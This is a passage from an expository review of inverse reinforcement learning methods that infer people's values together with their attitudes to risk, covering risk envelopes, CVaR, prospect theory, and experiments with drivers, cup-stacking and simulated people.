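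Laidlaw and Russell assume that the learner knows how likely a heart attack is given each patient's results, and that the doctor minimises expected loss. They leave prospect theory to future work, but the inferred loss depends heavily on the second assumption. If the doctor instead weights probabilities as the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment did for losses, she gives a 20% chance a weight of 0.26 and an 80% chance a weight of 0.67. A treatment threshold of 20% then means that a missed heart attack is only 2.6 times as bad for her as an unnecessary treatment. Observing her decisions about more patients would locate the threshold more precisely but would not correct the error that comes from assuming she minimises expected loss.

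### Choosing the questions

A learner can do better if it can set the odds itself. In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) have the learner offer a person a sequence of gambles and record her choices. They assume that she judges gambles by a weighted mixture of CVaRs, a family that includes expected cost. They do not give the learner her mixture or the cost she attaches to each outcome, only a finite list of candidate combinations that includes the correct one.

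They prove that for any two candidates on the list, the two predict different choices on at least one question. The theorem requires at least three outcomes with different costs. With only two, such as a crash and a trouble-free trip, the driver always takes the road with the lower chance of a crash, however much she minds crashing and whatever her attitude to risk.

A delay provides the third outcome. On roads with a crash risk of up to 10%, a driver who minimises expected cost and considers a crash as bad as a 1,000-minute delay makes the same choices as one who uses CVaR at α = 0.1 and considers it as bad as a 100-minute delay. A learner that can choose the question can distinguish them by offering a 150-minute delay that avoids a 20% crash risk. The expected-cost driver would accept, since she would tolerate up to 200 minutes, but the CVaR driver would refuse anything over 100.

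Cheng and colleagues tested the approach on simulated people, using 36 candidates. Random questions eventually identified the right candidate, as a second theorem guarantees, but took up to 5,000 rounds. The learner was much faster when it chose questions to separate the leading candidates. They also prove that if the costs are known, a single question with one option for each candidate can be enough, although they note elsewhere that people may choose badly when they have too many options.

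The theorems make two strong assumptions, that people never make mistakes and that the list of candidate risk attitudes includes the correct one. The simulated people never made mistakes either. In one test, Cheng and colleagues left the correct risk attitude off a list of 21. With well-chosen questions the learner eventually settled on the closest candidate, but with random questions it never settled on any. A close substitute may be good enough in practice, but the learner's growing confidence doesn't show whether it has found the correct attitude or only a substitute.

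The machine must still act even if several reward functions fit all the answers. Most methods pick one and treat it as correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever does least badly in the worst case across all of them. None of the models of behaviour they list includes an attitude to risk, but the idea also applies to the driver. Her indifference between the two roads at a 1% risk left four possible values for how bad she considers a crash, equivalent to delays of 1,000, 252, 244 and 100 minutes. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 550 minutes, which none of the four models gives, and it could be wrong by 450. If she then refuses a 150-minute delay to avoid a 20% risk, that rules out 1,000, and the best estimate falls to 176 minutes, with a largest possible error of 76.

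## How do algorithms infer values and risk attitude together?

Singh and colleagues assume that a person judges costs by some coherent risk measure, but they do not assume which one. Their algorithm therefore estimates the risk envelope, the set of probability distributions over which the person takes the worst case, rather than a single parameter such as α in CVaR.

### Ruling out probabilities when the costs are known

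Suppose a driver follows a car that may speed up, hold its speed or brake. Each probability distribution over these three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one outcome. Her risk envelope is a region of the triangle. The learner starts with the whole triangle, which would mean that she always plans for the worst outcome, and removes the parts that are inconsistent with her actions.

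On the motorway, the driver's best gap is 40 metres if the car in front brakes and 20 metres if it doesn't. Any other gap carries a penalty equal to the square of its difference from the best gap, and the learner is given this information. The driver keeps a gap of 28 metres, so her penalty is 144 if the car brakes and 64 if it doesn't.

If 28 metres is the best gap by her own standards, her envelope contains a distribution that gives this gap its highest expected cost, and under that distribution no other gap has a lower expected cost. With squared costs, the gap with the lowest expected cost is the probability-weighted average of the best gaps. That distribution must give braking a probability of 40%, because 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 = 28. The expected cost of keeping 28 metres is then 0.6 × 64 + 0.4 × 144 = 96, the highest that any distribution in her envelope can give. If braking has probability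 *b*, the expected cost is 64 + 80*b*, so *b* cannot exceed 40% in her envelope. The learner therefore removes the corner of the triangle where braking has a probability above 40%. If the car actually brakes 20% of the time, a risk-neutral driver would have kept only 24 metres.

In general, let $g(x,u)$ list the cost of action $u$ in state $x$ under each outcome. For an observed action $u^*$ in state $x^*$, the learner solves

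$$\tau' = \max_{v}\; g(x^*,u^*)^{T} v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla_u\, g(x^*,u^*)^{T} v = 0$$

over all distributions $v$ that it has not yet ruled out, and then removes every distribution whose expected cost is above τ′. The constraint is the optimality condition: under $v$, a slightly different action would not reduce the expected cost. (It has extra terms when the action is at a limit, such as full throttle.) This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

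In town, the best gap is 10 metres if the car speeds up, 20 if it holds its speed and 40 if it brakes, and the driver keeps a gap of 26 metres. Many distributions now give an average best gap of 26 metres, so the learner cannot identify her worst case among them. Of those the motorway cut allows, it uses the one with the highest expected cost, so that it never removes a distribution that belongs in her envelope. That distribution gives speeding up a probability of 20% and the other two outcomes 40% each, and its expected cost is 144. Among distributions that give braking zero probability, the new cut removes those that give speeding up more than 49%. Without the motorway observation, that limit would have been 85%.

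The remaining region is an *outer bound*. It contains her whole envelope, but it may also contain distributions she never considers. For example, a driver who thinks the car has a 20% chance of speeding up and a 20% to 40% chance of braking would choose exactly these two gaps, yet the region still includes the distribution in which the car is certain to hold its speed.

Singh and colleagues prove that the bound eventually predicts the same action as the true envelope in every situation, even if the two sets differ. This requires that costs are strictly convex in the action and that the demonstrations eventually cover the whole range of situations. In a simulation with three outcomes, the bound came close to the true envelope after about 20 demonstrations. But the proof also assumes that the person never makes a mistake. One careless choice could remove part of her true envelope from the bound,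 and later observations would never restore it.

Some observations add no new information, as when another motorway gap of 28 metres would only repeat the cut at 40%. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reduces this repetition by letting the robot choose what the person faces, as it can when it controls the car in front. The robot simulates the person's possible responses to each manoeuvre, works out the direction in which each response would cut the triangle, and favours manoeuvres whose cuts would differ from earlier ones. This made learning faster and more consistent on six randomly generated tasks with simulated experts. Chen and colleagues could not make the same comparison with people in a driving simulator, because people change their style from one run to the next. The method also assumes that the envelope stays fixed,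 but a driver who sees the robot brake often may come to expect it.

### When the costs are unknown too

Usually the learner does not know the person's costs either. Singh and colleagues write the cost as a weighted sum of features, such as how far she falls behind and how close she gets to the car in front. With $c(h)$ as the weight on feature $h$ and $\phi_h^{[j]}$ as the amount of that feature under outcome $j$, the expected cost is

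$$\sum_{j}\sum_{h} v(j)\,c(h)\,\phi_h^{[j]}$$

Both $v(j)$ and $c(h)$ are now unknown, and their product makes the problem nonlinear. Singh and colleagues replace each product with a new variable, $z_{jh} = v(j)\,c(h)$. The problem is linear in these variables, so the learner can make the same kind of cut in the larger space of possible tables of $z$. The learner can then predict actions directly from the region that remains, without separating weights from probabilities.

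Separating them is still useful, for example to predict what a person with the same attitude to risk will do when her costs change. Probabilities add up to 1, and the weights can too, because doubling all of them changes no choice. Adding along a row of the table therefore gives the probability of an outcome, and adding down a column gives the weight of a feature. Here are two possible tables for the driver:

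| Outcome | Table A: falling behind | Table A: too close | Table B: falling behind | Table B: too close | Row total in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Holds speed | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Brakes | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Column total | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

Table A has *rank one*, meaning every row is a multiple of the same row. Multiplying its row totals by its column totals gives every entry. Table B has the same totals, but no single set of weights and probabilities produces it, because the importance of getting too close depends on what the other car does. A learner that used table B's totals would recover table A, which assigns half as much cost to being too close when the car brakes.

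Requiring the table to have rank one would make the learner's problem non-convex and much harder to solve, because the average of two rank-one tables usually has a higher rank. Recovery is exact only if the learner has found the true region of tables and every corner of that region has rank one. In practice, Singh and colleagues suggest checking whether the corners are close to rank one and give similar weights. In a simulation with three outcomes and three features, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones after 200 demonstrations, ten times as many as when the costs were known.

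The new variables do not remove the ambiguity in the choice between the main road and the back road. One entry in that table is the weight on a crash multiplied by the probability of *no* crash. This entry never affects a choice, because a trip without a crash has no crash cost. The learner therefore cannot infer it, and without it cannot add up the column to get the weight on a crash. Features that vary under every outcome, such as the gap to another car, avoid this problem.

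### Planning over several steps

Singh and colleagues model driving as a series of decisions in which a driver prepares for the next manoeuvre of the car in front, then reacts once she sees it. The learner observes only her reaction to the manoeuvre that happened. Her plans for the other possible manoeuvres are unknown and enter the optimality conditions nonlinearly, so the method of cuts becomes intractable.

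For this case, Singh and colleagues turn to maximum likelihood. They fix the directions of the envelope's flat faces in advance and let the learner move each face in or out. In the triangle, for example, the faces could be a lowest and a highest probability for each outcome. The learner also has a guess at the cost weights, and it scores the driver's possible plans by working backwards from the end of her planning horizon:

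$$\tau_t(u) = \rho\Big(C_t(u) + \operatorname{softmin}_{u'}\, \tau_{t+1}(u')\Big)$$

Here $C_t(u)$ is the uncertain cost of following plan $u$ during stage $t$, and ρ takes the worst case over the envelope. The soft minimum approximates the score of the best plan for the next stage. As in the Boltzmann model, the probability of a plan is proportional to $\exp(-\beta\,\tau(u))$. The learner adjusts the envelope's faces and the weights to make the recorded driving as probable as possible.

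This recursion takes the worst case again at every stage, so the planner can ignore costs already incurred, which it could not do with a single CVaR of the total cost. But caution also compounds across stages. If the driver treats a 20% chance of braking as 40% at each stage, she treats the chance of braking twice in a row as 16% instead of 4%.

The number of possible futures also multiplies with each stage. To limit the number, Singh and colleagues grouped each driver's recorded movements into 15 typical plans for the first stage and 5 for the second. With four manoeuvres at each stage, each decision still has 15 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 1,200 possible futures, and a third stage with five plans would raise this to 24,000. The method tolerates mistakes and needed only a minute of driving from each person, but it no longer guarantees that the estimated envelope contains the true one.

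### Fixing either the reward or the attitude to risk

A simpler way to separate the two is to supply one and learn the other. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner the reward function and have it infer the attitude to risk. Their model applies a value function like that of prospect theory to surprises. A surprise is the reward a person receives, plus the return she can then look forward to, minus what she expected beforehand. Her score $Q(s,a)$ for an action is the expectation at which her transformed surprises average zero:

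$$\mathbb{E}\Big[v\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)\Big] = 0$$

The commuter's route with a change gives a return of −30 nine times in ten and −70 otherwise. Suppose her value function is a straight line on each side of zero, but disappointments count three times as much as pleasant surprises. The route then scores −40. Nine times in ten she does 10 minutes better than that, and once in ten she does 30 minutes worse, which counts as 90, so the two sides balance. If she is indifferent between this route and the 40-minute direct train, a learning algorithm will infer the factor of three, given that she cares only about time. With only two outcomes, that factor is equivalent to treating the 10% chance of a missed connection as 25%.

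The full model has four parameters: a multiplier and an exponent for gains, and another pair for losses. The learner adjusts them by gradient descent, so it must compute how a small change in each parameter would alter every score. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that these derivatives satisfy an equation much like the one for the scores, and that repeated updating solves both. They also replace the usual value function with a slightly smoothed one, because the original can be infinitely steep at the reference point. Gradient descent can settle on a poor answer, so they ran it from five random starting points and kept the best result.

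The tests of this method used only simulated people. With 1,000 recorded paths across a grid, the learned policy differed from the true one by less than 0.05 on average, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The error fell roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes about four times as many observations. In another test, the simulated person had a prospect-theory value function, but the learner assumed an exponential one. Its error was 0.054, compared with 0.015 for a learner that assumed the right form, although both learners found the person's most likely path.

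Ratliff and Mazumdar object that an earlier version of the method by Singh and colleagues does not distinguish the reward from the decision model. Singh and colleagues criticise Ratliff and Mazumdar's approach in turn, saying that the form of a person's utility function and risk measure is hard to know in advance, and that solving the whole planning problem again for each gradient step takes a lot of computation.

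In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) fix the attitude to risk and learn a richer reward, the reverse of Ratliff and Mazumdar's approach. In their model the reward for an action is random, and the learner infers its whole distribution. Methods that compare expected returns cannot do this, because they cannot distinguish two distributions with the same average. Wu and colleagues instead use *first-order stochastic dominance*. One train dominates another if, for every possible deadline, it is at least as likely to have arrived. Neither of the commuter's routes dominates the other, since the route with a change is more likely to meet a 35-minute deadline and the direct train is certain to meet a 45-minute one. The learner looks for rewards under which the person's returns come as close as possible to dominating those of its own policy.

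To train that policy, Wu and colleagues choose a risk measure in advance (CVaR at α = 0.05 in their main experiments). They say risk sensitivity serves mainly to help the algorithm learn the reward distribution. The method does not estimate how cautious the person is, so if she is less cautious than the chosen measure implies, the learned rewards may have to account for the difference.

### Fitting prospect theory and values together

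Tung and colleagues estimate values and risk attitude together from comparisons between actions. They describe each outcome of a robot's action by five features, including its clearance from pedestrians and its progress towards the goal. The learner computes a weighted sum of these features for each outcome, passes it through the CPT value function, and uses CPT's decision weights to combine the results into a score for each action. The difference between two actions' scores then goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training adjusts the feature weights and the CPT parameters together to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

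This requires a different question from the usual pair of video clips, because each clip shows only one outcome. Tung and colleagues ran 50 simulations of each action in each scene and used the results as the distributions that users compared. The users were also simulated. A real user would need some way to take in 50 possible outcomes, and how the robot presents them could affect the answer.

*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) fits a similar model to real people in a pilot study. Participants decided whether to make the effort to compensate for a disturbance that a robot might cause, with the probability of the disturbance set at one of five levels. For each person, the researchers found the cost of effort and the weighting function that best explained the choices, measuring effort relative to one unit of reward or loss. Varying the probability helps to separate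 the cost from the weights, but five levels allow only a limited check on whether the assumed weighting function has the right shape.

### Learning the planner itself

All these methods start from an assumed theory of risk. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the decision model from behaviour. They used a neural network, structured like a standard planning algorithm, that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Because the network is differentiable, the learner can train it to reproduce a person's behaviour when the rewards are known, or hold it fixed and adjust the rewards until its output matches the behaviour.

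Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that this cannot work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They admit that this is a strong assumption, and it may be especially doubtful for risk, since Tversky and Kahneman found no general trait of risk aversion. It also leaves open the anti-rational explanation. To exclude that, Shah and colleagues tried two alternatives:

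- The learner knows the person's rewards in some tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
- The person is close to optimal. The learner first trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal behaviour, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person.

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on 14-by-14 mazes with twelve kinds of simulated people. Some put off effort or looked only a few steps ahead, while others misjudged how often they would slip sideways. Half of them also made random errors. To score each method, the researchers planned optimally with the inferred rewards and measured the share of the maximum true reward this earned. Averaged over all twelve, a network trained to assume optimal behaviour earned 67%, and one trained to assume Boltzmann behaviour earned 80%. The methods that learned the planner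 earned about 90% with some known rewards and about 86% without them.

But the network was an imperfect planner. When the person was optimal, exact planning earned 98.1%, while the learned planners earned about 87%. Exact planning also did better for some people it modelled wrongly. One simulated person, the closest the experiment came to risk aversion, overestimated the chance of slipping and so took long detours around dangerous squares. Exact planning that assumed this person was optimal earned 98.9%, while the learned planners earned less than 90%. For a person who made random errors, however, the same method earned only 8.7%, against about 90% for the learned planners.

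Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner can do well in these mazes just by finding the best square, since going there and staying earns nearly the maximum. The test is therefore a poor measure of whether a learner has the right trade-off between, for instance, saving time and avoiding crashes, and the high score for the overcautious person does not show that ignoring caution is safe.

The assumption that people are close to optimal was essential. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on optimal behaviour, an agent pursuing the inferred rewards earned roughly nothing. Yet in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls, this version correctly predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves, compared with 64% for the version with initial training. A researcher choosing between the two versions by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one with useless rewards.

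### The cost of flexibility

The methods differ mainly in what the engineer has to supply:

| Method | Fixed in advance | Learned from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, cuts with known costs | Cost function | Risk envelope |
| Singh and colleagues, several steps | Cost features, directions of the envelope's faces | Cost weights, positions of the faces |
| Ratliff and Mazumdar | Reward function, form of the value function | Parameters of the value function |
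| Wu and colleagues | Risk measure | Distribution of rewards |
| Tung and colleagues | Outcome features, form of CPT | Feature weights, CPT parameters |
| Shah and colleagues | Network design, plus near-optimality or some known rewards | Planner and rewards |

Learning more from behaviour generally takes more data. Shah and colleagues used 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy giving an action for every open square of a maze. At least half of the 196 squares were open, so the data included the person's choices in more than 780,000 situations. No real person could supply that much data, but the learner could pool data from many people if it assumed that they all plan alike.

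Having to estimate even a few extra parameters can make a learner do worse. When Tung and colleagues simulated a risk-neutral user, a learner that assumed risk neutrality did better than one that also estimated the CPT parameters. An engineer who expects only mild risk aversion and has little data may therefore do better with the simpler model, even though it is wrong. For more flexible methods, the quality of the planning software also matters. Shah and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the imprecision of their network outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases, and recommended combining learned planners with what psychologists already know about those biases. They expected better planning networks to make the approach more practical.

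## What happened in experiments where the decision model was wrong?

Some researchers fit several decision models to a person's choices and compare how well each predicts what the person does. Others compare the inferred reward function with the true one, which is harder because a real person's reward function can't be observed. Chan, Critch and Dragan point out in *Human irrationality* that asking people for it would not help, since the experimenter would need to know which biases affect their answers. Studies with real people therefore mostly measure how accurate the predictions are, and the evidence about whether the inferred reward function is correct comes mainly from simulated people.

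### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues put ten people in a driving simulator and asked them to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car in front randomly carried on, sped up or braked (30% probability each), or changed lanes (10%). The participants knew the four manoeuvres but had to learn from experience how often each occurred. After a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to provide data for training the models and a second minute to provide data for testing them.

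The two models used the same cost features and Boltzmann noise. The risk-neutral model averaged costs using the true probabilities, while the risk-sensitive model took the worst case over a risk envelope fitted to the driver. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the car in front more accurately for all ten drivers, with errors 2.6% to 22.0% lower (10.6% on average). For relative speed, it did slightly worse for one driver and up to 23.1% better for the others.

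The driver with the largest improvement stayed about six car lengths back. According to the fitted envelope, this person treated the chance of braking as between 50% and 85%. When the gap fell below four car lengths at one point, the driver braked. The risk-sensitive model had given braking a probability of about 89%, whereas the risk-neutral model favoured moving even closer. The risk-sensitive model did clearly worse at four moments in this drive, but the cars were then five or six lengths apart and a collision was unlikely. For a driver who stayed about three lengths back, the two models did equally well, as expected, because risk neutrality is a special case of the risk-sensitive model.

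The models also disagreed about what some drivers wanted. These are the main weights they inferred for the driver who stayed six lengths back and for a second driver, whose predictions improved by 13% to 14%:

| Cost feature | First driver, risk-sensitive | First driver, risk-neutral | Second driver, risk-sensitive | Second driver, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting too close | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
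| Falling behind | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Difference in speed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Jerky acceleration | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Most of the first driver's weights barely change, so the better predictions came mainly from the envelope. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that adjusting the costs alone cannot reproduce such a person's caution. For the second driver, the risk-neutral model assigns more weight to matching the other car's speed than to keeping up with it, while the risk-sensitive model assigns far more weight to keeping up. The risk-sensitive model's better predictions favour its weights, but the driver's true weights are unknown.

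The risk-neutral model was also at a disadvantage because it assumed that the drivers knew the true probabilities. The car in front braked about 12 times a minute, so a driver could easily misjudge how often it braked. In the second driver's envelope, braking has a very *low* probability, which looks more like a mistaken belief than a fear of collisions. The study did not include a risk-neutral model with fitted probabilities, which would have helped to separate false beliefs from caution.

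### Yellow lights and stacked cups

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for being late. The chance of the light turning red was either 5% or 95%. At 5%, accelerating was the better choice on average, but most people still stopped. When one option was much better on average, people chose it 93% of the time, so they were not answering carelessly.

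The researchers fitted two Boltzmann models to these answers, one with expected reward in the exponent and one with CPT. They scored each model by the logarithm of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares of people choosing each option are from the actual ones. CPT scored −5.7 and expected reward −3.3, where lower is better. The difference came from the 5% case, as the models did about equally well at 95%.

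The expected-reward model could not have done well at 5% risk because, as with the commuter, it never gives the option with the lower expected reward more than half the probability. When most people stop, the closest it can get is an even split. CPT had six adjustable parameters to the expected-reward model's one, and Kwon and colleagues seem to have scored both models on the same answers they had fitted them to. In a follow-up with simulated drivers, they fixed the risk at 95% and made the drivers run the light. CPT again fitted better, and they concluded that its advantage depends on people choosing against expected reward, whether by being too cautious or by taking too much risk.

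The second task was to build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed four times in five, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people who answered online chose the stable tower, and CPT scored −8.7 against −1.3. The test of this difference has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches not the 50 people but the 30 parameter settings the researchers drew when fitting each model. The test therefore shows that the fitting procedure gives consistent results, but not that another 50 people would choose the same way.

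Ten people then built towers with the real arm. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with the arm using the expected-reward model and one with it using CPT. They built the stable tower in 75% of these trials. With the expected-reward model, the arm often reached for the cup the person wanted, because the model predicted that the person would build the unstable tower. With CPT, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance.

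This is direct evidence that a wrong decision model can inconvenience real people. It is weaker evidence for CPT, because a robot that had only counted people's choices in the practice rounds could also have predicted that they would choose the stable tower. The robot was also given the points and the odds, so it did not have to infer what people wanted.

Kwon and colleagues ran a stricter test with 17 people and two mazes. They fitted the models to each person's route through one maze and used them to predict the route through the other, and CPT predicted better. In one choice, 12 of the 17 gave up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth only 1.25 on average. In another, 15 avoided a 5% chance of losing 10 points, although accepting it would have earned them more on average. At least ten people must therefore have sought a small chance of a large gain and avoided a small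 chance of a large loss, as in the fourfold pattern. CVaR can explain only the second choice.

CPT has also done well on real roads, but in comparisons with different models. In *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) used recordings of cars entering a roundabout to predict whether a driver would yield or go first. Their CPT model beat a rule based on the time to a collision, and it matched a neural network while needing much less training data. They did not test the same model with expected utility in place of CPT, so the result does not show how much CPT contributed.

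### Good predictions from the wrong values

Lazzati and Metelli prove that a model can fit a person's behaviour and still be wrong about her, even when the learner knows the rewards and infers only her utility function. In some environments, two utility functions fit everything the person does but lead to different choices when the odds or the rewards change.

For example, a person who turns down an 80% chance of 130 dollars for a sure 100 could have the utility function $x^{0.5}$, which makes the gamble worth 83 dollars to her, or $x^{0.84}$, which makes it worth 99.70. Both explain her refusal. If the chance of winning rises to 85%, the gamble is worth 94 dollars under the first function and 107 under the second, so she would refuse it under the first and accept it under the second.

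Lazzati and Metelli also show that a machine's policy can be almost optimal under one of the two functions but much worse under the other, which could be the person's own. Observing the person in many environments helps, and knowing her optimal policies for every possible set of odds and rewards would identify her utility function exactly. Singh and colleagues tested their models behind the same erratic car, with the same odds, so their test could not detect errors that appear only when the odds change. Kwon and colleagues' second maze had different rewards, which made it a better test.

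A learner can behave well even when the values it has inferred are wrong. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into a lane and gave the learner the correct decision model, including how many steps ahead each driver planned. They compared the inferred weights with the true ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are in the same proportions. For a driver who planned seven steps ahead, the similarity was only 0.35. Yet a car using the inferred weights scored 0.86, on a scale where 1 is the best possible driving and 0 is driving straight on at a constant speed. For a driver who planned three steps ahead, the similarity was much higher, at 0.999, but the score was only slightly higher, at 0.94.

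The decision model was correct, so the poor weights in the seven-step case came from ambiguity rather than misspecification. Researchers who attribute wrong values to a wrong decision model should therefore also show how well the correct model does.

### Simulated people with known values

Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, made such a comparison with two simulated people trying to leave a room by different doors without hitting each other. Each weighed the other's possible moves as CPT describes. A learner inferred 25 reward values for each person from 100 of these encounters.

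The correlations between inferred and true rewards for the two simulated people were 0.87 and 0.89 with a CPT-based learner, but 0.62 and 0.46 with a risk-neutral learner. Some of the risk-neutral learner's errors may have nothing to do with risk, because the learners also differed in how they modelled the interaction. The simulated people reasoned only one or two steps about what the other was thinking, and only the CPT-based learner allowed for this. The risk-neutral learner also treated the other person's path as known in advance, which removed the uncertainty that the simulated people were reacting to.

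Tung and colleagues changed only how the learner evaluated gambles. In their simulation of a robot among pedestrians, they gave the users known weights and compared their CPT learner with what they call an expected-utility learner. That learner set each outcome's utility equal to its reward, which made it risk-neutral, so the experiment does not show how a learner with a curved utility function would have done.

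When the users followed CPT, the CPT learner improved steadily with more comparisons, while the risk-neutral learner remained worse. The CPT learner again did much better when Tung and colleagues repeated this with users who were more averse to losses and distorted probabilities more strongly. Even the milder users overweighted rare events more than people typically do, because the researchers put parameters from Tversky and Kahneman into a different weighting formula. With 50 simulated outcomes per action, the rarest has a probability of 2%. If it is a loss, its weight is 7.7% under the researchers' formula, compared with 6.2% under the original.

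Tung and colleagues describe the result as better recovery of the reward function, but they measured *regret*, the value a user loses when the learned model chooses for them. Regret depends on choices, so a learner can have low regret even with the wrong weights. Suppose the driver follows CPT and considers a crash as bad as a 252-minute delay. A risk-neutral machine that uses this value will accept a delay of only 2.5 minutes to avoid a 1% risk of a crash, where she would accept ten, so it has regret at this level of risk. If it instead uses the wrong value of 1,000 minutes, it will accept ten minutes, as she would, and have no regret.

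Lower regret thus shows that the CPT learner's choices were closer to those the users would have made. The risk-neutral learner may also have distorted the weights, as Tung and colleagues suggest, and the earlier calculations make this likely. Showing it would require comparing the learned weights with the true ones, which Tung and colleagues do not report doing.

Wu and colleagues gave each learner ten demonstrations from cautious simulated robots, which had been trained with CVaR on tasks with a rare but severe penalty for moving fast. An established method that maximises expected reward did worse than their own method, which they attribute to its risk neutrality. A program that only copied the robots' actions, without inferring any reward, did moderately well. These methods differ in many ways, so a comparison within their own method is more informative. When they replaced the full distribution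 of returns with its average, the learner became worse at reproducing cautious behaviour.

### When learning is worse than not learning

Chan and colleagues went beyond risk and compared eight kinds of departure from perfect rationality, including random error, short-sightedness and pessimism. They generated 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. The learner started with a *prior*, the probability it gave each reward function before seeing any behaviour, and updated these probabilities after observing up to 30 of a simulated person's actions. The researchers measured the probability it then gave to the true reward function.

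A learner that assumed noisy rationality could end up giving the true objective less probability than it had at the start, in which case it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour. Whether the decision model was correct affected the inference far more than which bias the person had.

The gridworld in these experiments, a small map with a hole and two rewards, shows how this happens. A short-sighted person may walk to the nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to consider the distant one. The Boltzmann model assumes that she considered both, so it infers that the distant reward is worth little more to her than the near one, or even less. It treats each further walk to the near reward as more evidence for this.

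Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can help a learner that models it correctly. Suppose a person chooses between nothing and an option worth either 1 or 2 points to her. A perfectly rational person always takes the option, so her choice does not reveal its value. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 88% if it is worth 2, so how often she declines it is evidence of its value. A bias also helped in the merging task, where the learner had four possible reward functions to choose from. The learner typically gave the true one a probability of 50% after watching a driver who planned three steps ahead, but only 25%, the same as chance, after watching one who planned seven steps ahead.

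In the random environments, every bias except the one based on prospect theory was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. That bias transforms the reward at each step so that large amounts count for less and losses can count for more than gains, but it doesn't distort probabilities. A person with this bias acts like a rational person with different rewards, which may be why her behaviour reveals nothing extra.

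The result therefore does not show that behaviour under CPT is uninformative, because probability weighting is a large part of CPT. The pessimism in the study is closer to the driver's caution, since it makes bad outcomes seem more likely the worse they are. At one setting, a 10% chance of something 10 points worse than the alternative is treated as a 23% chance. Optimism has the opposite effect, and strong optimism was the most informative of the biases tested.

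An engineer can benefit from modelling a bias without knowing its exact strength. In many cases, Chan and colleagues found that a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did a learner that confused two types of short-sightedness, looking only a fixed number of steps ahead and giving too little weight to later rewards. They did not test a similar swap between models of risk, such as CPT and CVaR.

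### Simpler ways to limit the damage

An engineer who cannot identify the bias can at least avoid overestimating how rational people are. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) found that overestimating rationality can severely damage reward learning. Fitting the rationality parameter β to people's behaviour improved reward learning, even when the people had systematic biases that the Boltzmann model does not describe.

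If the learner knows that the commuter cares only about time, and sees her take the slower direct train nine mornings in ten, the best-fitting β is zero. The learner will then treat similar choices as random and draw no conclusions from them. This keeps it from wrongly inferring that she likes the direct train, but it also learns nothing about how much she dreads arriving late.

A more elaborate model can also be riskier, as Tung and colleagues found when they fitted CPT to a risk-neutral user. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies people who may be choosing their actions to teach a robot what they want. A robot that assumes people are teaching can learn more when they are, but will misread people who are just doing the task. Milli and Dragan prove that assuming people are just doing the task is more robust when the robot may be wrong about them, and their experiments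 with human data support this.

### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. If the driver has never heard of the back road, she will take the main road every day. A learner that assumes she knows both roads will infer that she considers a crash very bad, although she made no decision about risk.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) measured the effect of such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. They simulated people crossing four grids with patches of lava, and gave the robot a wrong list of the routes each person could have taken. They defined regret as the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right list. Reaching the goal was worth 2 points.

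The median regret was zero for every type of error tested, so a wrong list often did no harm, but the average regret varied widely. When the robot's list included all of the person's routes plus a better one the person did not have, the average regret was 0.23. When the list also left out some of the person's routes, the average rose to 2.06 and the worst case to 24.7.

In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of the person's true preferences. One simulated person could choose between only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of possible routes left out the other bad route and included shorter routes with less lava, so the person seemed to have picked the worst one available. The robot concluded that the person liked both lava and long routes. Similarly, a driver who chose a road with a 10% crash risk over one with a 30% risk could seem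 to prefer danger if the learner thought her alternative was a safe road.

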